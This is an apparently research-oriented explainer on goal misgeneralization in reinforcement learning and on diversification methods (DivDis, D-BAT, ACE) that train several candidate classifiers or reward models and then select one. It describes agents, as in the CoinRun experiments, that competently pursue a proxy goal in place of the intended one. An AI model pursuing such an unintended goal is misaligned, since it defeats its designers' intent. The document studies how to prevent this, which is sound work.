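# Training several candidate reward functions to prevent goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning

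## Why training can leave an agent's goal undetermined

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent stays competent in new surroundings but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. This can happen when two goals earn the same score in every situation the agent meets during training, because the score then does not determine which goal the agent learns.

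One proposed remedy is to train several candidate reward functions that all fit the rewards seen in training, but to train them to disagree about new situations. The developer then uses a little extra information to choose among them. The technique comes from image classification, where models predict labels rather than rewards.

### A coin that is always on the right

The usual illustration is CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The coin gives the only reward, and a level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or reaches the limit of 1,000 time steps.

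In reinforcement learning terms, the *agent* is the program that controls the character. Its *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that maps what is on the screen to an action. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each step, and a *reward function* is the rule that assigns those numbers. An *episode* is one playthrough of a level.

*Discounting* multiplies a reward that arrives after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The agent maximizes the expected sum of these discounted rewards. Cobbe and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999 because a perfect player needs between 50 and 500 steps per level. A coin at step 50 then keeps about 95% of its value and a coin at step 500 about 61%, so the agent has some reason to hurry but still has good reason to finish long levels.

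CoinRun's levels are *procedurally generated*, meaning a program builds each one from a seed number and can make as many as needed. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones.

A *reward model* is a network that learns to predict reward from examples, and its output then serves as the reward for training an agent. CoinRun does not need one because the game's code computes the reward. But a developer who wanted to hold several candidate rewards at once would need several reward models.

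The levels vary, but the coin is always at the right-hand end. "Reach the coin" is the *intended reward*, the reward function the designer wants the agent to pursue. "Reach the right-hand wall" is a *proxy reward*, a different reward function that agrees with the intended one throughout training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels like these and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

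### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, a paper named after the game, give a compact definition. Let $R$ be the intended reward, $E$ the set of training environments and $E'$ the set of test environments. Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $\pi^R$ for a policy that maximizes the expected reward under $R$. The agent undergoes goal misgeneralization if there is some proxy reward $R'$ for which

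$$\pi|_{E} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E} \approx \pi^{R}|_{E}$$

$$\pi|_{E'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{E'}$$

The vertical bar means "restricted to". The top line means that in the training environments, the agent behaves like a maximizer of the proxy, and a maximizer of the intended reward would behave the same way. The bottom line means that in the test environments, the agent still behaves like a maximizer of the proxy, but a maximizer of the intended reward would behave differently. Any good CoinRun player satisfies the top line. A player that runs past a coin in the middle of the level on its way to the wall also satisfies the bottom line.

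The definition sets no threshold for $\approx$, though much depends on it. Langosco and colleagues instead compare two explanations of the agent's path, one in which it is maximizing some reward and one in which it is following a fixed rule with no aim. They diagnose goal misgeneralization when the first explanation fits better and the intended reward is low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they formally define goal-directedness but not "low reward". This matters because an agent that always runs right will hit some coins by accident, and someone has to decide how many accidental coins still count as failure.

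Either version distinguishes the failure from plain loss of competence. Langosco and colleagues show the difference on a small grid, where a policy has learned to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal square. If the goal is moved, the policy may still go to the old goal square, which is goal misgeneralization. If the start is moved instead, the policy may repeat a memorized string of steps and get stuck, which is a loss of competence. They computed the probability that each path was goal-directed and got 0.9999 for the walk to the old square and 0.07 for the memorized steps. This distinction can be measured on a grid small enough to list every possible goal, but they concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

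The distinction also changes what a designer should do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world responds to its actions and another of reward. Improving the world model should reduce the agent's mistakes, but if the reward model is systematically wrong, the improvement also makes the agent more efficient at pursuing the wrong goal.

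Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the failure can occur even when the reward is correctly specified. CoinRun is a clear example because the game rewards only collecting the coin. An agent that runs past the coin scores poorly on the reward it was trained on, whereas an agent that exploits a badly written reward scores highly on it.

### Labels that fit two concepts

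Image classifiers face the same problem in a simpler setting. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a training set of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could get every label right by using either the animal or the background. This is a *complete spurious correlation*, meaning that two features agree on every labeled training example, so the labels don't show which feature to use. In the more familiar, incomplete kind, a few cows stand on sand, and a training method can give those images extra weight, but a complete correlation leaves no such images. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) calls the correct generalization "fundamentally underspecified" in such cases, and lists goal misgeneralization as one of the problems where this happens.

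More data of the same kind, such as more images of cows on grass, cannot separate classifiers whose error on the training distribution is already close to zero. Lee and colleagues observe that any two such classifiers make nearly identical predictions on images from that distribution, so held-out images from the same source separate them no better than the training images did.

A formula from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, makes the same point from a different angle. They model a learner as choosing the hypothesis $p$ that minimizes

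$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the hypothesis, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of bits per label that the hypothesis wastes by predicting imperfectly. As $N$ grows, the second term dominates, which is why a larger dataset often drives a learner off a crude shortcut. Under complete correlation, however, the animal classifier and the background classifier both have $D(p) = 0$. The size of the dataset drops out of the comparison and the simpler hypothesis wins at every $N$. (The limiting case follows from the formula. The shortcuts in their experiments mostly predicted the label less well than the intended feature did.)

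*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy reward in that level is also optimal for the intended reward. Such a level never produces a training signal against pursuing the proxy. CoinRun levels with the coin against the right-hand wall are all non-distinguishing. Procedural generation doesn't change this, because it varies the platforms and monsters but keeps the coin at the wall.

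The obvious fix is to add training levels with the coin elsewhere. That works when the designer can train on such levels and has a trustworthy reward for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an adversary to search for levels where the agent falls short, so nobody needs to know the proxy beforehand, but their method still needs a reliable reward in the levels the adversary finds. They write that other assumptions may be necessary if no level available before deployment distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy. Training several candidate reward functions is meant to handle a similar case, in which the developer can see the new levels but gets no reward information from them.

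### Why the simpler feature tends to win

Training that leaves the goal ambiguous can produce an agent with the wrong goal, but it does not have to. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which calls this situation "goal-environment ambiguity", proves only that training in it *may* result in goal misgeneralization. The outcome depends on the learning procedure. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the weights, each reducing the current error. This process tends to settle on the simplest feature.

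This bias toward simple features can be extreme. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined images of handwritten digits to images of vehicles, pairing zeros with cars in one class and ones with trucks in the other. One standard network reached 95.4% accuracy using the vehicles alone, yet all four network designs trained on the joined images relied only on the digits. Scrambling the digits reduced these networks to guessing, while scrambling the vehicles had no effect on their outputs. On synthetic data, networks relied on a single simple feature instead of 249 complex ones, even when the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and the complex features were always right.

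LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, worked out the mechanism for a two-layer network. In their data, the label depends on whether two input bits differ, but a third bit, the shortcut, matches the label almost all the time. The network's weight on the third bit grows exponentially from early in training. Soon the network classifies most examples confidently, so the errors that drive further learning become small and it never learns the intended feature, which combines the other two bits. As the number of input dimensions grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third bit matches the label and to 0% on those where it does not. The theorem applies when the correlation between the third bit and the label approaches 100%, which is the case of interest here. For weaker correlations, they have preliminary evidence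 that the network eventually learns the intended feature as well, without forgetting the shortcut.

Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to benefit from the same bias in reinforcement learning. They add that a proxy may give feedback more often than the intended reward, which would make it easier to learn from. It is unclear how well these factors predict a particular agent's goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats it as an open problem to predict from an agent's training history what it will do in unfamiliar situations.

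### Keeping more than one hypothesis

If the labels permit two answers and training reliably produces the simpler one, a developer can train a classifier for each. Lee and colleagues do this in two stages. In *diversification*, they train several *hypotheses*, which are classifiers that each fit the labeled *source data*, and push them to disagree on *target data*, which are unlabeled images from the new situation. Each hypothesis is usually a *head*, a small output layer on a shared network. With cows and camels, one head can learn to classify the animal and another the background, since both fit the source labels but give different answers for a cow in the desert. In *disambiguation*, someone labels an image on which the heads disagree, and a single picture of a cow on sand is enough to choose between these two.

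Nobody has to suspect the background in advance, but the target data must contain some examples on which the two underlying concepts disagree. The share of these examples, called the *mix rate*, considerably affects how the methods perform.

*Agree to Disagree* (2022), which proposes a related method, gives a geometric reason for using several hypotheses. The best classifier for the new situation is somewhere among those that fit the training data, but nobody knows where. A single trained classifier may be very far from it, but a set spread as widely as possible among the candidates should include at least one that is close.

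Training several candidate reward functions differs from using an ordinary ensemble, which averages the predictions of independently trained networks. Averaging works when the networks make different mistakes, but simplicity bias leads them to make the same one. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles on their synthetic data still ignored every complex feature.

Lee and colleagues measured the difference using photographs of land birds and water birds, edited so that the background matched the bird in every training image. They reported each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks got 34.8%. Applying the disambiguation stage to independently trained networks raised that only to 36.0%, while two diversified heads reached 82.4%. The 36.0% is probably the most informative figure because it isolates the selection step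 and shows that extra labels help very little when every candidate relies on the background. Averaging candidates that do differ would be a mistake, because an animal classifier and a background classifier would cancel each other out on a photograph of a cow in the desert.

In principle, the same method can be applied to reinforcement learning by replacing the photographs with frames from the game and the labels with the presence or absence of reward. Each hypothesis becomes a reward model. The coin corresponds to the animal and the right-hand wall to the background, and frames from levels with the coin elsewhere serve as target data. Someone then picks the right reward model, and the agent trains on it. Armstrong and colleagues built an agent along these lines using the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), from the company Aligned AI. They wrote in 2023 that they knew of no earlier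 work applying diversification to reinforcement learning.

A classifier, however, only has to be right about the images it is given, whereas an agent seeks out the states its reward model scores highest, including states unlike any in the source or target data. It remains open whether a method that can tell cows from pastures can also tell coins from walls, and whether the reward model it produces stays accurate once an agent starts maximizing it.

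## How image classifiers are trained to hold several hypotheses

Suppose every training image in class 1 shows a red circle and every image in class 0 shows a blue square, while the unlabeled target data also include a few blue circles and red squares. Ideally, one head would learn to classify by color and another by shape.

Three methods attempt this: DivDis (short for Diversify and Disambiguate), D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) and ACE. All three minimize a loss with two parts:

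$$\sum_{i=1}^{F} \mathcal{L}_S(f_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_T(f_1,\dots,f_F)$$

Here $f_i$ is head $i$, $F$ is the number of heads, and $p_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that head $i$ assigns to label $y$ for image $x$. The source loss $\mathcal{L}_S(f_i)$ is the average of $-\log p_i(y \mid x)$ over the labeled images, so it is close to zero when the head assigns high probability to the correct labels. The target loss $\mathcal{L}_T$ depends only on the heads' predictions for unlabeled images, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The methods differ mainly in $\mathcal{L}_T$, particularly in how much disagreement it requires between heads.

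### A forerunner that needs no target data

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, got their diversity from the training images alone. They trained a collection of classifiers and penalized each pair for responding to the same features. For classifiers $g_i$ and $g_j$, the penalty at training image $k$ is

$$\nabla g_i(h_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(h_k)$$

where $h_k$ is the list of features that a shared network extracts from the image. The gradient $\nabla g_i(h_k)$ records how strongly the classifier's top score responds to a small change in each feature. The dot product is large when both classifiers respond strongly to the same features in the same direction. At a training image, the source loss makes all the classifiers give the same answer. The penalty makes those answers change in different ways as the image changes, so the predictions drift apart with distance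 from the training data.

Teney and colleagues left the choice among the classifiers to a separate stage, in which a developer can test them on a small labeled set from the new situation or have an expert inspect them.

The weakness is that classifiers with different gradients can still learn the same concept. *Agree to Disagree* tested the penalty with two classifiers on images made of two joined digits. Neither classifier captured either digit well unless the penalty was weak, and then the gain in diversity was marginal. The paper attributes this to the many ways gradients can be orthogonal (have a dot product of zero) while encoding identical information. More classifiers may help, and the original experiments used up to 96. The later methods instead compare predictions on target images, which directly shows whether two classifiers differ on the images that matter.

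### DivDis makes the heads statistically independent

DivDis is a two-stage method by Lee and colleagues. They point out that rewarding two heads for giving opposite answers can fail to make them use different features. For any classifier $f$, an "adversary" that outputs the opposite of $f$ on every target image disagrees with it completely but uses exactly the same features.

They aim for statistical independence instead. Two heads are independent on the target data if knowing one head's answer gives no help in guessing the other's. *Mutual information* measures the departure from independence:

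$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j)=\sum_{a}\sum_{b} p_{ij}(a,b)\,\log\frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}$$

The sums run over the possible labels $a$ for head $i$ and $b$ for head $j$. The term $p_i(a)$ is the average probability that head $i$ gives to label $a$ over a batch of target images. The term $p_{ij}(a,b)$ is the average, over the same batch, of head $i$'s probability for $a$ times head $j$'s probability for $b$. If the heads are independent, the numerator and denominator are equal, so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero. Otherwise the sum is positive. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and two heads that always agree on a balanced batch have a mutual information of $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

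This loss has a loophole. A head that gives the same label to every target image is independent of every other head, because a constant answer carries no information. So Lee and colleagues add an optional term against such degenerate heads:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i)=\sum_a p_i(a)\,\log\frac{p_i(a)}{p(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the developer's guess at how common label $a$ is in the target data, usually its frequency in the source data. The term is zero when the head's overall label frequencies match the guess, and grows as they move away from it. The complete loss for DivDis is

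$$\sum_{i=1}^{F}\Big[\mathcal{L}_S(f_i)+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{j\neq i}\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j)\Big]$$

with separate weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for the two target terms.

The heads train together on one shared network. Each step draws a batch of source images and a batch of target images, computes the three terms and adjusts all the weights at once. This takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training, mostly because the network processes two batches.

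In a small test with points on a plane, both heads spent roughly the first hundred steps learning to fit the source labels with similar boundaries, and their mutual information rose. It then fell, and the boundaries diverged until each head used a different coordinate. With 20 heads, each restricted to a straight boundary, the boundaries covered the range of lines that fit the source data.

### D-BAT rewards disagreement on every target image

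*Agree to Disagree* bases its method, D-BAT, on a worst-case argument. Suppose that an ordinary classifier $f_1$ fits the source data and that some unknown classifier $f^*$ is right on both the source and the target data. Nobody can measure how often the two disagree on target images, because those images have no labels. But $f^*$ also fits the source data, so its disagreement with $f_1$ cannot exceed the largest disagreement possible among classifiers that fit that data. D-BAT trains a second classifier to reach that maximum.

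For two labels, the loss on a single target image $x$ is

$$\mathcal{A}(x)=-\log\Big(p_1(0\mid x)\,p_2(1\mid x)+p_1(1\mid x)\,p_2(0\mid x)\Big)$$

The expression in large brackets is the probability that the two classifiers give different labels, if each draws its label independently from its own predicted probabilities. When both are 99% sure, this probability is about 0.98 if they disagree, which gives a loss of 0.02, and about 0.02 if they agree, which gives a loss of 3.9. The loss goes to infinity as agreement becomes certain.

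D-BAT computes this loss separately for each target image and averages the results, so the loss is well defined even on a tiny batch. DivDis, by contrast, needs a batch large enough to estimate how often each pair of labels occurs.

D-BAT trains separate networks one after another. The first is trained in the ordinary way and usually learns the simplest feature, such as color. D-BAT then freezes it and trains the second to fit the source labels while disagreeing with the first on target images. Training both at once was less stable and tended to produce two fairly complicated classifiers, losing the simplest one, which is sometimes the right one.

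*Agree to Disagree* includes a proof that this procedure works in an idealized case. Color $C$, shape $S$ and label $Y$ are each 0 or 1, and all three are always equal in the source data. The first model has learned to predict $Y=C$. The second model must match it on the source data and disagree with it on the target data. The first model predicts 1 for a target image with $C=1$ and $S=0$, so the second must predict 0. For a target image with $C=0$ and $S=1$, the second must predict 1. Since the second model also matches the source labels, it predicts $Y=S$ and has learned shape.

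The proof averages over only those two kinds of target image. Real target data would normally also include red circles and blue squares, for which color and shape give the same label and a correct pair of models should agree. D-BAT would train the models to disagree on those images too.

A very small weight on the disagreement term can limit this pressure. The weight ranged from 1 down to $10^{-6}$ across the original experiments, and the smallest value worked best on a set of tumor images from several hospitals. *Agree to Disagree* attributes this partly to the similarity between the target and training data, which means that pushing the models to disagree can force the second one to make plain errors. Large networks also need smaller weights, because they can more easily disagree on target images while still using the same feature to classify the training images.

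### ACE asks for disagreement on only a few images

This version of ACE appeared in September 2025, two years after the CoinRun experiment that used a method of the same name. Daniels and colleagues designed it for target data in which the concepts agree on some images and disagree on others. Its target loss applies only to the images on which the heads are already closest to disagreeing.

Two heads can disagree in two ways, with head 1 predicting 0 and head 2 predicting 1, or the reverse. Daniels and colleagues call these *disagreement groups*, written $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The developer sets a *lower bound on the mix rate*, $\bar r$, which is a guess at the smallest share of target images on which the two concepts disagree. By default, ACE splits this bound equally between the groups, giving each $\bar r/2$. Each training step then goes as follows.

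1. For every target image in the batch, compute the probability that it belongs to each group. For $(0,1)$ this is $p_1(0\mid x)\,p_2(1\mid x)$.
2. For each group, select the $k$ images with the highest probability, where $k$ is the number of images in the batch times the group's bound, rounded down.
3. Treat the group's labels as if they were the true labels of the selected images, and train both heads on them.

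Written out, the target loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_T=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in \text{Top}(0,1)}\big[-\log p_1(0\mid x)-\log p_2(1\mid x)\big]+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in \text{Top}(1,0)}\big[-\log p_1(1\mid x)-\log p_2(0\mid x)\big]$$

where $\text{Top}(0,1)$ is the set of $k$ images selected for the first group and $\text{Top}(1,0)$ the set selected for the second. The published experiments used batches of 64 target images. A bound of 0.1 therefore selects three images per group, and the heads get no push at all on most of the batch.

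The method amplifies existing differences between the two heads. Because they start with different random weights, they disagree slightly more on some images than on others. If the images they disagree on most tend to be the blue circles and red squares, training on them makes the heads differ more clearly, which improves the next selection. If the first selections are mostly wrong, the same feedback could reinforce the mistakes.

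A gradual schedule reduces that risk. The bound starts at zero and rises in a straight line to its final value:

$$\bar r_t=\min\left(\frac{t}{\mathcal{T}}\,\bar r,\;\bar r\right)$$

where $t$ counts training steps, $\mathcal{T}$ is the length of the ramp and $\bar r_t$ is the bound in force at step $t$. In practice the bound goes up after each pass through the training data. When Daniels and colleagues removed the schedule, a version with a final bound of 0.5 did substantially worse on target data with low mix rates, while a version with a bound of 0.1 lost only a little. This fits the idea that asking for too many disagreements too early does the damage.

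Splitting the bound equally is a mistake when one kind of disagreement is rare. One of their datasets consists of celebrity photographs where hair color always coincides with gender in training. One disagreement group makes up 49% of the target images and the other 1%. Splitting a total bound of 0.1 in half would require 5% of the images to come from the group that makes up only 1%. For datasets like this, they pool the groups and select the most probable disagreements of either kind.

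ACE also differs from the earlier methods in giving the selected images definite labels. Training therefore rewards heads that are confident about these images, which pushes the decision boundaries into regions with few images. Daniels and colleagues expect this to favor human concepts such as color and shape over blends of the two, because they assume that few images lie on the border of a natural concept. The definite labels also keep training stable when both heads learn at once, so ACE does not need to train them one after the other, as D-BAT does.

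### A hundred images worked through

The three losses score the same solution differently, as an example with 100 target images shows. Half the images are red and half are blue, and half show circles and half show squares. Color and shape give the same label on 80 of them (40 red circles and 40 blue squares) and different labels on the other 20 (10 red squares and 10 blue circles). The mix rate is 0.2. Suppose training has succeeded perfectly, so that head 1 classifies by color, head 2 by shape, and both predict every label with full certainty.

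D-BAT still penalizes the 80 images on which the heads correctly agree. If both heads assign their answers a probability of 1, the loss is infinite. If they assign 99%, each of the 80 images has a loss of 3.9, and the average over all 100 images is about 3.1.

For DivDis, each head gives each label half the time, so $p_i(a)\,p_j(b)=0.25$ for every combination. The heads agree on label 1 for 40% of images, agree on label 0 for 40%, and disagree in each direction for 10%. The mutual information is

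$$0.8\,\log\frac{0.4}{0.25}+0.2\,\log\frac{0.1}{0.25}\approx 0.376-0.183\approx 0.19 \text{ nats}$$

The term against degenerate heads adds nothing, because both heads use the labels equally often. The 0.19 nats is small compared with the 0.69 for two identical heads, but because it is not zero, the heads can still lower their loss by moving away from the right answer.

ACE with a bound of 0.1 selects five images for each group. Ten images belong to each group, and the heads that are certain rank those ten highest, so all the selected images have the right labels and the loss is zero.

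The comparison becomes more informative when other pairs of heads are included. The table assumes certain heads that use both labels equally often.

| Pair of heads | Images they disagree on | DivDis loss (nats) | Images D-BAT penalizes | ACE with a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color and color | 0 | 0.69 | 100 | Penalizes every selected image |
| Color and shape | 20 | 0.19 | 80 | Zero loss |
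| Two independent heads | 50 | 0 | 50 | Zero loss |
| Color and its exact opposite | 100 | 0.69 | 0 | Zero loss |

On this target data, the DivDis loss is lowest for the pair of heads that disagrees on 30 more images than color and shape do, and the D-BAT loss is lowest for the pair that disagrees on 80 more. ACE penalizes only the pair that never disagrees and scores the other three equally.

### When the correct pair gets the lowest loss

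Daniels and colleagues put this comparison in terms of *proper scoring*, an idea from the theory of forecasting. A scoring rule $S(p,q)$ assigns a loss to a prediction $p$ when the truth is $q$. The rule is proper if no prediction can beat the truth:

$$S(q,q)\le S(p,q)\quad\text{for every } p$$

Here the truth $q$ is the set of correct labels under both concepts, and $p$ is the two heads' predictions. The paper proves a condition for each target loss, assuming that the concepts agree on all the source data.

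**DivDis** is proper only when the two concepts are independent on the target data. Mutual information is never negative and is zero only under independence, so any other correct pair loses to an independent one. For two-label concepts, independence fixes the mix rate at

$$r^*=q_1(0)\,q_2(1)+q_1(1)\,q_2(0)$$

where $q_1(0)$ is the share of target images that the first concept labels 0, and the other terms follow the same pattern. If both concepts split the images evenly, $r^*$ is 0.5. Imbalance moves it. In the celebrity photographs, the two concepts become independent at a mix rate of about 0.75.

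**D-BAT** is proper only at a mix rate of 1. Its loss reaches zero only if the heads are certain to disagree on every target image, and a correct pair of heads meets this condition only when the concepts disagree on every one of those images.

ACE is proper whenever the bound for each disagreement group is no higher than the group's true share. The correct heads can then fill each selection with images that belong to that group. If the bound is too high, ACE has to select some images on which the concepts agree, which adds to the correct pair's loss. In the hundred-image example, bounds of 0.1 and 0.2 are low enough, but 0.3 is too high.

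Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, had already derived the same best mix rates for DivDis and D-BAT in a different way. They describe target data by the *spurious ratio*, the share of images on which the two concepts agree, which is one minus the mix rate. Their example uses straight-line classifiers on points in a square, with the first classifier fixed on the wrong coordinate. They compare the second classifier produced by D-BAT with the one produced by a version of DivDis that trains one classifier at a time. At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT learns the correct line and DivDis learns a diagonal that mixes the two coordinates. At 0.5, DivDis learns the correct line and D-BAT learns the exact opposite of the first classifier.

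This settles an earlier disagreement between the two methods' inventors. *Agree to Disagree* calls mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure to use", because two exactly opposite classifiers have as much of it as two identical ones. In the supporting experiment, minimizing mutual information gave the wrong diagonal line and maximizing disagreement gave the correct one. But the target points in that experiment came only from the regions where the two coordinates imply different labels (a mix rate of 1). In the original toy task of Lee and colleagues, the target points covered the whole square (a mix rate of 0.5). Each side was right about its own data but could not know the mix rate of other people's data.

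A loss must be proper to identify the correct pair reliably, but that is not enough. Daniels and colleagues note that ordinary training, with no target loss, is trivially proper. It never penalizes the correct pair, but it never penalizes two color classifiers either. ACE has a milder version of this problem, since three of the four pairs in the table get a loss of zero. (The source loss rules out a classifier that is the exact opposite of color only if that classifier is also the opposite on the source images.) To reach color and shape, ACE relies on the network's preference for simple boundaries, the pressure toward regions with few images, and the initial differences between the heads.

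Unrelated features can satisfy the target loss too. If the target images are slightly darker than the source images, for example, a head could classify by color in bright images and do the reverse in dark ones. It would fit every source label and disagree with a plain color classifier on every target image without learning anything about shape. *Agree to Disagree* reports the general problem as a limitation of D-BAT when distinguishing source from target data is easier than learning a different feature. Daniels and colleagues name it as one of two fundamental limitations of ACE. They suggest penalizing differences between the network's internal representations of source and target images, which would make it harder for a head to treat the two sets differently.

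### Choosing the settings without target labels

All of these methods have settings to tune, including the learning rate, the weight $\lambda$ and when to stop training. Developers usually tune such settings by measuring accuracy on held-out labeled data. When the spurious correlation is complete, held-out source data cannot guide tuning, because a pair of color classifiers already scores perfectly on it. Labeled target data could, but the methods are meant for cases where almost none exists.

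Lee and colleagues argued that accuracy on source data was good enough for tuning DivDis because it rose and fell with accuracy on target data across a grid of settings. The main grid used bird photographs in which a few training images broke the link between bird and background, so a classifier that relied on the background lost some source accuracy. When the correlation is complete, relying on the background doesn't lower source accuracy.

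For ACE, Daniels and colleagues hold out some labeled source images and some unlabeled target images, and add the source loss and target loss on them. They compute this total with the weight set to 1 and the bound fixed, so that runs are comparable, then choose the run and stopping point with the lowest total. This requires no target labels. Across five datasets, the total tracked test accuracy almost perfectly for ACE. For DivDis and D-BAT, it was reliable only when the mix rate suited the method. Source loss alone was misleading for ACE, because lower source loss went with lower test accuracy.

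The result makes sense given the proper-scoring conditions. Held-out loss is a good guide to accuracy when accurate heads get a low loss, which they do under ACE as long as the bound holds. The selection procedure therefore shares ACE's main weakness, which is that someone has to choose the bound.

Daniels and colleagues propose to choose the bound by training with a range of values and comparing the held-out loss. In the hundred-image example, with heads that are 99% sure, the target loss for the color and shape pair is 0.04 at bounds of 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.3, color and shape agree on a third of the selected images, and the loss jumps to 3.1. The highest bound before the jump is the best estimate of the true mix rate. In a real run, the heads would adapt to the bad labels, so the loss would rise less abruptly.

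They found a very strong signal on artificially joined images and a moderate one on photographs. But they describe their rule for deciding when the loss had risen too far as ad hoc, and they chose its threshold knowing the true mix rates and the test results. The rule also takes many training runs. A developer with a rough idea of how often the concepts disagree might do as well by setting a cautious bound. Prior knowledge can also rule out a disagreement group entirely, and in a later experiment with language models they dropped one of the two because it could not occur.

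### Picking a head with a few labels

Once diversification has produced several heads, someone has to choose one. Lee and colleagues rank the target images by how much the heads disagree about each:

$$\sum_{i\neq j}\big|f_i(x)-f_j(x)\big|$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is head $i$'s predicted probabilities for image $x$. A person labels the $m$ images with the highest totals, and the head with the most correct answers on them is selected. In the hundred-image example, the highest-ranked images are red squares and blue circles. Labeling one red square as class 0 is enough to reject color and choose shape.

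Labeling images at random is less efficient, though it lets people do the labeling before training starts. Each random image has a 20% chance of being one on which color and shape disagree, so it takes 14 labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Lee and colleagues also give a general guarantee for random labels. To pick the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to label

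$$m=\frac{2\,(\log 2N-\log\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

images, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. For the color and shape heads, $N=2$, $\Delta=0.2$ and $\delta=0.05$, which gives about 220 labels. The guarantee is far more pessimistic than the direct calculation because it also covers heads that make scattered errors. It does show the right dependence, though. Doubling the number of heads adds little to the bill, while halving the gap between the two best heads quadruples it.

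A single model's uncertainty is a poor substitute for disagreement between heads. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why, for the common practice of labeling the images on which a model is least confident. A model that has learned a spurious feature will be confidently wrong about exactly the images that would expose the mistake. A color classifier is as confident about a red square as about a red circle, so this method would instead select images of some murky color, and the classifier would learn little from their labels. With a second head that uses shape, the two heads disagree about the red square, which puts it at the top of the list for labeling.

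In the original 2022 results for this stage, DivDis with 4 labeled target images beat two alternatives that used 128, both on the bird photographs with a complete correlation and on similar celebrity photographs. One alternative added the labeled images to the training set, and the other retrained the last layer of an ordinary classifier on them. On joined images of digits and vehicles, one well-chosen label was enough to find the better of two heads, and 32 labels worked when chosen at random. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels for most photograph experiments.

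The comparison with 128 labels somewhat favors DivDis, because the alternatives did not have the unlabeled target images that DivDis used in its first stage. DivDis arguably replaces many labels with many unlabeled images, which is still worthwhile when images are much easier to get than labels. Later work provides little evidence of how well the labeling stage performs. Benoit and colleagues assumed an oracle that always picks the best head, and Daniels and colleagues used test labels to match heads to concepts, because both mainly wanted to know whether the right head existed.

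A person can sometimes choose between the heads without any target labels. Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer, to a training image that joined a digit to a vehicle. Both heads gave the same label, but one depended on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knows that the task is about vehicles can choose the second head from this one image. This works when the competing features occupy different parts of the image. Color and shape occupy the same part, so highlighting a red circle would not show which of the two a head used.

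## What independent tests of the classifier methods found

Choosing between heads helps only if one of them has learned the intended concept. Benoit and colleagues, at EPFL and IBM Research, tested when DivDis and D-BAT produce such a head. They invented neither method and ran both from the inventors' published code. Because an oracle picked the head in their tests, a developer with only a few labels would probably get somewhat worse results.

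### Changing the mix rate

Their main test used the joined images of digits and vehicles. The vehicle was the intended concept, and the digit was completely correlated with it in training. They varied the mix rate of the target data, then measured accuracy on test images where the digit did not help predict the vehicle.

D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, as the theory predicts. At other mix rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Both methods' accuracy fell to chance as the mix rate approached 0, which no method of this kind can avoid.

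Changing the weight on the disagreement term did not fix this, even when Benoit and colleagues chose the best weight separately for each mix rate, using labeled images that a developer would not have.

The drop was much smaller on the celebrity photographs. D-BAT averaged 84.6% at a mix rate of 1, 82.8% at 0.5 and 74.6% at 0. A version of DivDis that trains one classifier at a time averaged 84.8%, 86.1% and 73.2%. Having some target images that break the correlation therefore raised accuracy by 8 to 13 points, while having the ideal share of them added only one or two more. These figures are averages over all photographs, so they could hide a larger loss on a rare combination such as blond men.

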